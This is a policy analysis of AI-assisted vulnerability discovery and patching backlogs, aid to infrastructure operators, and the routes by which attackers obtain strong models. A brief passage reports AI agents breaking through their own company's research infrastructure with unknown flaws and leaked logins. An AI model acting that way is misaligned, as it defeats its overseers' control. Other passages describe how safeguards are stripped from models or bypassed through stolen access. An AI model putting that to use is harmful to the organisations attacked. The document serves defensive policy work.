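Some reported flaws will never need a patch. A report can be a false alarm, or a maintainer may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing because attackers can't normally reach it. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The comparison covers only flaws that the maintainers had rated themselves, so it may not represent the rest.

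Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also found discrepancies in Anthropic's records. In early September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. The withdrawals made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of reviewed findings were real. The doubt is reasonable, but the 245 withdrawals and the 91% figure can both be right, because Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix as real, and it also withdraws entries for clerical reasons. The number of patches is a better measure of benefit, as Anthropic says.

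Maintainers patched about 24 of the reported flaws a week between late May and late August, and about 21 a week from then until November. Over the whole period, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### From finding to fixing

In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. Anthropic had also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. The steady pace of patching since then suggests this support had not yet relieved the shortage by November, though the pace might have fallen without it.

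Companies that fix their own code can work much faster, and Anthropic gives this as a main reason its business customers patched so many more flaws than open-source projects did. A company can assign paid staff to the problem and doesn't have to coordinate with volunteers. By May, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

OpenAI tried to bring some of that capacity to open-source projects with Patch the Planet, which it launched in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask maintainers what help they want. They then look for flaws with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand, remove duplicates and reassess severity. They also write and test patches, and the maintainers decide which changes to accept. The first projects included curl, Python and Go.

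Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase. In the first week it filed 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Later totals in OpenAI's *Daybreak* cover 65 projects:

| | Patch the Planet | Anthropic's open-source scan |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 65 | 680 |
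| Flaws | 1,885 identified | 5,087 reported |
| Patches accepted or released | 458 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of flaws | 24% | 12% |
| Patches per project | 7.0 | 0.9 |

These figures favour OpenAI's approach, but they don't prove that it works better. The projects OpenAI worked with had agreed to take part, and it may have chosen well-organised ones. It also counts patches that maintainers have accepted, even if they haven't released them. Still, the difference in patches per project is large enough to suggest that an engineer who brings a tested patch helps a maintainer more than a report alone does.

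Review by maintainers remains a limit, because a model can propose a change within minutes, but maintainers who accept it have to support it for years. Of the 661 patches Patch the Planet had produced, maintainers had not accepted 203, either because they hadn't finished reviewing them or didn't want them.

The programme also produces tools that could remain useful during a halt. Trail of Bits, for example, used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing laboratory, which feeds programs huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones break them. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that it would normally take at least several weeks. Another tool uses published flaws to search for similar mistakes in other code. Maintainers can run both tools without a stronger model, although every flaw the tools find adds to the maintainers' work.

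A patch can also disable exploits that people already have. During safety tests, OpenAI found a Firefox vulnerability that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which teams demonstrate new exploits. OpenAI reports that the patch prompted five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. Several of them had probably found the same flaw independently, so criminals could have found it too.

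### What repairs tell attackers

A patch protects the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers have long studied patches for this reason, but this used to take skill and time. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed that attackers had an AI tool that turned newly released patches into exploits and launched them with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Google thinks it may be more efficient for attackers to target patched flaws than unknown ones, because a patch gives the model much less code to search.

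The tool's operator had also stored data stolen from victims on the same server. This shows that the operator was attacking real organisations, but not how often the tool itself succeeded. Many AI-written exploits fail. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes many supposedly working exploits that don't work but that defenders still have to spend time assessing.

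Other evidence suggests that attackers are getting faster. Two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers were disclosed in August, and within a day security researchers had used models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on models hit hundreds of organisations. An organisation that installs patches once a month would have patched too late.

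Public discussion of a patch for open-source software can expose the flaw before the patch is released. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, relays an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after a patch was posted for public discussion, someone's automated system began probing a website for the flaw. The patch would normally have been released within a week or two.

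Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could locate a flaw when given only a rough idea of it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. A reader's summary below the post lists some of his proposals, such as developing fixes in private and releasing new versions continuously. Private development would deny attackers early hints, but it would also exclude volunteers who might notice a mistake in the patch.

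Anthropic's ledger is one example of a record that gives no hints about the flaws it lists. For each flaw, Anthropic first publishes only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. The project's name stays secret until the disclosure period ends.

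Keeping flaws secret for a long time is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably found them in the meantime. An attacker could have done the same. Anthropic therefore has to choose between delaying reports, which gives others time to find the flaws, and sending them to maintainers who can't keep up.

This complicates the case for vetted access, because attackers who never get the restricted model can still learn from the resulting patches about flaws they would not have found themselves. A weaker model may be good enough to exploit those flaws. The defenders' lead then protects an organisation only if it installs the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. This is an inference, since Google has not reported that attackers used patches from Glasswing in this way.

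### Weaknesses in cryptography

Repair may take much longer when the flaw lies in a method that thousands of programs share. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* discussed weaknesses that the two companies had found and reported to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

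Without the details, outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are or whether a small change would fix them. If the problem is a programming mistake in one library, its maintainers can patch it like any other. If it lies in the mathematics, every program that follows the method correctly has the same weakness. Cryptographers would first have to agree on a replacement, and then the makers of browsers, bank cards, phones and industrial equipment would have to adopt it without cutting off devices that support only the old method.

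SHA-1, a widely used method for computing digital fingerprints, shows how long replacing a flawed cryptographic method can take. Researchers published a serious theoretical attack in 2005, and others demonstrated a practical one in 2017. In December 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set the end of 2030 as the deadline for phasing it out. A new encryption method also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, because the attacker can keep the copies and decrypt them once an attack on the old method becomes practical.

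Private disclosure is difficult here because no single maintainer can fix the problem. The people who need to replace the method are spread across the world, and telling all of them would amount to publishing the weakness. Telling only a few leaves everyone else exposed and keeps most cryptographers from checking the result or working on a replacement. Even a general announcement might encourage rivals to look in the right place, since a rumour can be enough to help someone find an ordinary software flaw. A new mathematical attack is probably much harder to reconstruct, though.

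Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement announced no pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong if other countries or laboratories are close behind. A pause would also delay the search for replacements, which may be the slowest part of the repair.

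### Time and people during a halt

None of these sources discusses a training halt, so its effect on repair has to be inferred. A halt would mainly give maintainers more time. Without one, a stronger successor model could add thousands of reports before maintainers had dealt with the ones they already had. For a cryptographic weakness that takes ten years to repair, a halt of several years would help far more than a few months of early access.

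Extra time alone would not clear the existing backlog quickly. At the average pace since May, about 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws in Anthropic's count, even if they received no new reports. If half of those flaws needed no patch, the work would still take almost two years. At least 28,000 more candidate flaws had not gone through outside review or reached a maintainer, and a halt on training would not remove them.

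If the halt permits inference, existing models could draft patches, run tests and remove duplicate reports. Maintainers would still have to decide what their software should do and take responsibility for each change. AI companies might have engineers to spare during a halt and could lend them to open-source projects, but they would need to learn unfamiliar code and earn the maintainers' trust.

Someone would also have to pay for this work for as long as the halt lasts. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its models over six months for maintainers, local governments, infrastructure operators and others. It also reports $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security. Credits let a project run more scans, but they don't pay a maintainer to review the results. A government that wanted to use a halt to repair software would do better to fund maintainers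 and engineers for several years than to pay only for more scanning.

A halt would also leave attackers with the models they already use to develop exploits from patches. If maintainers cleared their backlog quickly, attackers would have many more patches to study, and organisations that were slow to install them could be in greater danger than before.

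## Getting the benefit to utilities, hospitals and other operators

Water utilities and hospitals often have good reasons to delay installing a patch. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) points out that both need systems running all day, so patching every vulnerability is disruptive and often unnecessary. Installing a patch can mean restarting the computer that controls a pump. Staff also have to test the patch first, because a faulty update can disrupt operations, as one from CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024.

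### Why patches stay uninstalled

Some devices never get a patch. Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that usually control pumps and valves, can stay in service long after the manufacturer stops supporting them. The FBI and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, warn in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers routinely target unsupported devices because they no longer receive security updates. Even if a vetted model finds a flaw in such a controller, no one may ever write a patch for it.

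Operators also depend on suppliers, who may know the equipment better. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned water utilities about cellular modems that suppliers or contractors had attached to controllers, often for remote maintenance. These modems may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans, so its staff may not know they need protecting.

Many organisations have too few people for this work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Large companies also miss patches. The credit agency Equifax began patching a serious flaw within days of its announcement in March 2017 but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and stole records on about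 148 million Americans. An accurate list of the company's software would have helped more than another vulnerability report.

An operator that can't install a patch can often isolate the system instead. It can put a controller behind a secure gateway that accepts commands only from known computers, or turn the controller's key switch to a position that blocks changes to its program. It can also turn off remote access, though a technician may then have to drive to a pumping station to fix a fault. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise running equipment by hand so they can keep working if they lose control of a device.

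Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, favours redesigning systems so that even a successful attack does limited harm. For example, a mechanical valve can release excess pressure whatever commands a hacked controller sends to the pump. The laboratory argues that such redesigns are becoming more competitive as the cost of constant monitoring rises. They would be particularly useful during a long training halt, because the valve works equally well against attacks using an old model and attacks using a stronger one that might follow the halt. This point about a halt is our inference, not the laboratory's proposal.

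### Why attackers may stop overlooking small operators

Murphy and Stone argued in August 2025 that trailing-edge organisations had survived with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce. Attackers didn't have time to exploit every vulnerable organisation, so a small one with little worth stealing could reasonably hope to escape notice.

As an invented example, suppose an attack needs $20,000 of skilled work and has a 10% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. The expected income is $5,000, so a criminal looking for profit won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes worthwhile even though the target is no weaker.

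Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks and removes clues investigators use, such as an attacker's coding habits and working hours. It also shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and a working exploit, so trailing-edge organisations would have to patch faster than today's good practice requires. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall makes little difference to an organisation that never adopts the defensive tools.

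In late July 2026, attackers hit water systems across the United States. They targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota in a single week, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and others had flooding. Officials told some residents to boil their water.

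CISA later put the total for July at more than 100. SC Media's headline, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, counts these as utilities, but *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes them as internet-exposed systems, and one utility may have several. Either way, they are a tiny share of the roughly 152,000 public water systems reported in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

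The attacks show that small utilities can't rely on going unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Many of the controllers were connected to the internet through a modem with no firewall, and it takes little skill to reach them and lock operators out by changing passwords and network addresses, as the attackers did. The group CyberAv3ngers had already broken into controllers with default passwords in 2023. Investigators suspect Iran-linked attackers in most of the July cases, and a group that wants visible disruption doesn't need a ransom to make an attack worthwhile.

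The July warning concerned Rockwell Automation controllers and did not mention AI, but there is more direct evidence of AI use from August. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies had found attackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The agencies described the activity as probable preparation for later attacks, and said AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such tools. Experts told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how attackers break in but helps them understand specialised equipment more quickly. Attackers once had to obtain the device or study its manuals to learn how it worked.

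This supports the mechanism Murphy and Stone describe, but nobody has shown how many of the year's attacks would have failed without AI. Their argument also fits small waterworks better than hospitals. As Just Security notes, criminals have targeted poorly defended hospitals and schools for years, partly because such organisations struggle to resist ransom demands.

CISA's main remedy in July was to disconnect the controllers from the internet, which doesn't require new reports of software vulnerabilities. A model that found forgotten modems by comparing equipment lists, network settings and mobile phone bills might have been more useful to these utilities than one that could break into a well-defended company.

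### One water utility, three ways to help

Suppose a utility serves 20,000 people and has two technicians but no security staff. A controller at the utility's pumping station no longer gets patches, and a contractor once attached a modem to it. The office also runs monitoring software with a serious flaw that the software's supplier hasn't found. A capable model could help with all of this, but the results depend on who runs it.

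If the utility uses the model itself, a technician first has to apply for access and collect the network records. The model might then find the modem and suggest firewall rules. The technician has to decide whether those rules would also block legitimate commands to the pump. Ee and Kraprayoon call the knowledge and tools needed for such decisions a "trust layer", which an organisation can't build quickly. The utility probably doesn't have the monitoring software's source code either, which would make the software's flaw harder for the model to find.

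Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. If checking the utility's network with a smaller model cost $200, the same work with Mythos would cost about $5,000. The smaller model would probably be good enough to find an exposed modem, so it makes more sense to spend the $5,000 on software that thousands of utilities share, where one discovery can protect them all.

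A security provider could use the model on behalf of 200 utilities. The provider could employ engineers who understand pumps, test changes on a spare controller and send someone to remove the modem. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had given several victims similar network set-ups, which may let attackers repeat a successful attack. Similar set-ups could also let a provider reuse a successful repair. But if each visit took two days, 200 utilities would need 400 days of an engineer's time, however quickly the model worked. The provider would also need access to many utilities' systems, which would make it an attractive target.

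The software supplier could run the model on its own source code, find the flaw in the monitoring software and patch it for every customer. The utility would only need someone to install the update, and wouldn't need vetting or model credits. However, the supplier might know nothing about the modem, and the manufacturer of the old controller might refuse to patch it.

| Who runs the model | Forgotten modem | Unsupported controller | Flaw in monitoring software |
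|---|---|---|---|
| The utility | The model may spot it if staff supply the records | The model can suggest ways to isolate it | The model may miss it without the source code |
| A security provider | An engineer can find and remove it | An engineer can isolate or replace it | The provider can install a patch once one exists |
| The software supplier | Remains in place | Remains unpatched unless its manufacturer makes an exception | The supplier can patch it for all customers |

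This utility would benefit most from access through both the supplier and the provider. Direct access makes more sense for a large utility with its own security team, which knows the utility's systems better than an outsider does.

Attackers also target suppliers. In August, they leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies technology to water utilities. Denis Calderone, a security executive, told SC Media that the files included product diagrams and customers' configurations, and warned that attackers could feed them to a model without safeguards to create tools tailored to that supplier's equipment. Anyone who helps many operators therefore needs stronger security than a single operator does.

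### Deciding who gets help and delivering it

Defence is harder to speed up than attack. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes this to tasks such as checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining systems, which have to fit together across an organisation. The government-backed programme that Ee and Kraprayoon propose would deal with these tasks as well as access to models.

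A government would first choose whom to help. It could start with cloud companies and security providers that have many customers, or with operators whose failure would do the most harm. Ee and Kraprayoon would put energy, water, transport and communications ahead of most other civilian systems. They would also consider recovery time, because a well-protected power grid may recover within hours while a damaged water plant may take days. Shared equipment also deserves early attention. The four vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in network edge devices, such as those that connect an office to the internet.

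Someone then has to turn a general model into a tool for a particular workplace. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories build "digital twins", simulations of industrial control systems, so that engineers can test tools without endangering a real plant. Operators would try the tools and report problems, and would keep control of important decisions until a tool had proved reliable. A US programme called UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch software flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulations of whole hospitals.

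The last step is to send engineers to install the tools and work alongside staff. Ee and Kraprayoon also mention a national service programme that would train people for this work. They expect the market to neglect trailing-edge organisations because they are a small, fragmented group of customers, and because hospitals and utilities compete for staff with richer employers such as banks. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by three policy experts, likewise calls for hands-on help for small water systems, stronger defences for large ones and federal support for both.

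Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose a US federal strategy for differential access. A task force that includes the intelligence agencies would identify the systems most important to national security. The government would then negotiate agreements with AI developers to give federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to the strongest models and to cheaper ones. It would also test AI systems that look for weaknesses in federal networks by attacking them. If those tests succeeded, CISA could offer similar systems to utilities and local governments.

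Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want national laboratories, developers and operators to build AI tools that recommend other ways to protect systems that operators can't patch. These tools would combine information about current attacks with details of the operator's network. For example, a tool might advise a hospital to isolate an old scanner this week but wait until the next maintenance to isolate a less exposed one.

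The strongest reason for federal leadership is that the government knows more about foreign attackers than AI companies do and can pay for work that isn't profitable. Its recent record is less encouraging. According to Sabin, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities but withdrew the requirement after legal challenges from states and industry groups. Mayuresh Dani, a research manager at the security company Qualys, told Sabin that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources and uncertainty over federal grants leave communities more vulnerable. Access to AI models would do little for a utility with two technicians if there were no money for installation.

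A training halt would make the choice of models in these agreements more important. Developers often make a capability cheaper through distillation, a form of training that a strict halt could prevent. A government planning a halt would so have good reason to ask developers to finish cheap security models before it starts. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for cheaper models but do not discuss a halt.

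### What companies offer operators

In October 2026, Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure. The programme uses these companies to reach operators. Its 11 founding partners include the industrial security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and the equipment supplier Rockwell Automation, whose controllers attackers targeted in July.

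Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, Johnson (2026) quotes the company as saying that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix", and reports that it plans to start with a small group of providers to learn what works. Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of US states.

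It is unclear who will pay to run the models. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't specify whether partners would get free access, or how they would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. Several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but Anthropic didn't say how many systems had been repaired.

Anthropic also provides support as credits for its models. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source developers and critical infrastructure. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports a separate programme that offers up to $15 million to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. If every recipient got $100,000, the money would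 reach 150 governments.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment, announced on September 3, is far larger, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that it is credit for the company's own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promises training and technical help but doesn't specify how much will go towards people.

OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. Participants get Daybreak access, guided training and help with repairs, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many are taking part. Separately, OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government entity, including those that protect utilities.

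The most concrete account of help for operators comes from OpenAI, which offered states and utilities affected by the summer's water attacks up to $1 million in credits, access and technical assistance. It reports that teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. This suggests that a model can help during an emergency, but OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities it helped or how many fixes were made. The results on its Daybreak page cover open-source projects, not operators.

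In September, OpenAI agreed to give Ukraine's cybersecurity officials access to Daybreak models. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ukraine plans to use them to sort through system logs, list equipment, analyse code, confirm vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kushneruk said the country faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year and wants the models to help its defenders work faster, not replace them.

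Johnson also reports a pledge of over $1 billion in subsidised use to support the agreement. The sum is close to the global commitment OpenAI announced three weeks earlier, so it is probably not separate money for Ukraine. The agreement is too new to have published results, but Ukraine's earlier experience shows the value of preparing to work without computers. Russian hackers shut down part of its power grid in 2015, but when they attacked its railway's online systems in 2025, the trains kept running.

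## How comparable capability reaches attackers

Giving defenders a model first helps only while attackers lack anything comparable. Some attackers may get the restricted model from the vetted-access programme, through a dishonest user, a careless supplier, a stolen account or stolen weights. Others can avoid the programme by downloading an open-weight model, or by using a model that another developer has distilled from the restricted one or trained to be just as good. Vetting can't stop the second group, so its value depends heavily on which routes attackers use.

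### The unauthorised access to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, several people outside Project Glasswing began using it. Information Security Buzz says they belonged to a group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg first reported the story, and Fortune (2026) summarized its main findings. One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The group had used Mythos continuously since the release and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later.

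According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. One member said the group only wanted to try new models and meant no harm. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the breach stayed within the vendor's environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems.

The known harm was slight, largely by luck. In two weeks, a criminal group with the same access could have found flaws and written exploits that would keep working after Anthropic cut off its access. The access came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so even perfect checks on the 50 or so Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. The length of the access suggests that Anthropic may have watched the vendor's environment less closely than a dangerous model requires.

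A developer can reduce this risk by giving a supplier's staff access only to the models they need for their work and applying the same login and monitoring rules to staff as to customers. It should also assume that outsiders will learn where a restricted model is, and ensure that knowing the location isn't enough to gain access.

### Dishonest users and resold accounts

Nobody seems to have publicly reported an approved Glasswing or Daybreak member using the access for an attack, but people with ordinary accounts have misused public models. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic has since published an analysis with 13,873 observations of malicious activity. These appear to be individual actions, so the number of attackers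 is probably much smaller.

Identity checks make it harder for attackers to join a restricted programme, but a thief can take over the account of someone who has already passed them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers offering AI subscriptions at discounts of 70% to 90%. The sellers sign up under false identities or hijack real customers' accounts. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a marketplace that sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers and accepted PayPal.

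When attackers run models with stolen credentials, the victims often pay for the computing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that some victims have faced fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Amazon found groups linked to China using stolen credentials to run models that then searched for more credentials (Greig, 2026, in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

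So far the market seems to deal mainly in public models. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one service found by Okta's researchers, Poison Claude, advertised several versions of Opus and Sonnet but not Mythos. This is mildly encouraging, although someone with a stolen Mythos account might well keep it private or sell it quietly. Buyers of a public model also still have to get past its safeguards, while the buyer of a vetted team's account would face looser ones.

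Hardware security keys and short-lived API keys make accounts harder to steal. Spending limits can also help, because a reseller with many customers uses far more computing than one hospital's security team. But a limit that is too low would interrupt honest work, since a defender scanning a large program may also use a lot of computing in one night.

### Stolen weights

Attackers who steal a model's weights can use them indefinitely without monitoring, whereas a developer can shut off a stolen account once it notices the theft. No theft of a restricted frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed, but related thefts make the danger credible. In 2024, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

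A capable model can also defeat an AI company's security. Brockman writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents first broke through the company's own research infrastructure by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked logins. The agents were already running inside the company, so an outside thief would face more obstacles. But if a model of that strength leaked, thieves could use it to try to steal the next model's weights.

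Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer employees access and limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them. If the weights take up one terabyte and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave, copying them out takes at least 100 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. Customers can still use the model under such a limit because text answers contain very little data.

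### Distillation

Distilling a model requires a large number of its answers, but not its weights. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

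The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies used a grey market of intermediaries to get around geographic restrictions, according to a summary of the advisory on TheNote, so resold accounts help distillers as well as criminals.

China rejected the accusation the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters writes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in earlier talks. Distillation is common and legitimate in itself, but the American companies object because their terms restrict using their models' answers to build a competitor.

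People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities over time, because American companies are getting better at detecting distillation.

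The amounts fit the more modest view somewhat better. Leading models are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so a few billion can only be a small part of a Chinese model's training data. But a small number of excellent worked examples can matter a lot in post-training, so the token count alone can't show which view is right.

Restricting a model makes it harder to distil, since the distiller first needs access. This protection is weaker when the public can use the same model with stronger safeguards, as with Claude Fable 5.2. A distiller might get few answers about attacks but many about reading, testing and repairing code, skills that also help in finding flaws. Developers can look for customers who send huge numbers of similar questions, but a company that spreads its questions over thousands of accounts is hard to spot.

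### Open-weight models

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model needs no account and faces no monitoring. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, says that even older models such as DeepSeek's work well enough with good supporting software, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness in about 90 minutes.

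Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied an attacker who relied on DeepSeek and made little use of Western models. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) counts 460 targets and says the attacker, probably one person, chose DeepSeek after trying Claude and others. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to work the attacker did by hand, so the number of targets is better evidence of how many systems such an agent can target than of how often it succeeds.

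Criminals can also remove whatever safeguards remain. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, found criminals running customised models with the safeguards removed (SiliconANGLE, *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use*, 2026). Nobody can revoke a downloaded model, so the developer's best chance to limit misuse is before release.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering took away only about a sixth of the improvement, though it doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

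This result suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general ability with code, which a developer can't remove without making the product much less useful. People who download the weights may also be able to restore some of the lost skill with post-training. Filtering is still worth doing if it costs little, because some attackers won't bother to retrain a model. But it would also leave some defenders with a less capable model, including teams like the one at Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused.

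A developer could keep the weights private instead, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November. That would limit misuse far more, but researchers and small companies would lose a model they can study and run themselves.

### Independent development

A rival developer can reach the same capability independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks soon after Mythos Preview did, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents both models as part of a continuing trend. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could not keep the capability scarce once another company had it and could set its own access rules.

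Few attackers can train such a model themselves. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive models, while most other attackers would use ready-made ones (ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). A criminal gang benefits from a model that a developer builds independently only if the developer releases it or fails to protect it. Common rules on release would reduce this risk, but they would have to cover every developer near the frontier. Just Security similarly says that safeguards must also cover Chinese open-source models.

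### Which routes a halt would close

None of these sources considers a training halt. The effects below are inferences, and they assume that defenders may keep running existing models:

| Route | If one company or country halts | If every country halts |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest user or supplier | Stays open | Stays open |
| Stolen or resold account | Stays open | Stays open |
| Stolen weights | Stays open | Stays open, and the weights stay valuable for longer |
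| Distillation | Stays open to developers outside the halt | Large training runs become illegal, but small ones may not |
| Open-weight models | Stronger ones keep appearing | Existing ones stay in use, but few stronger ones appear |
| Independent development | Stays open to developers outside the halt | Closes, as far as countries comply |

A halt by only one company or country would leave each of these routes open to someone. It could even help a distiller abroad, because the models it is trying to match would stop improving.

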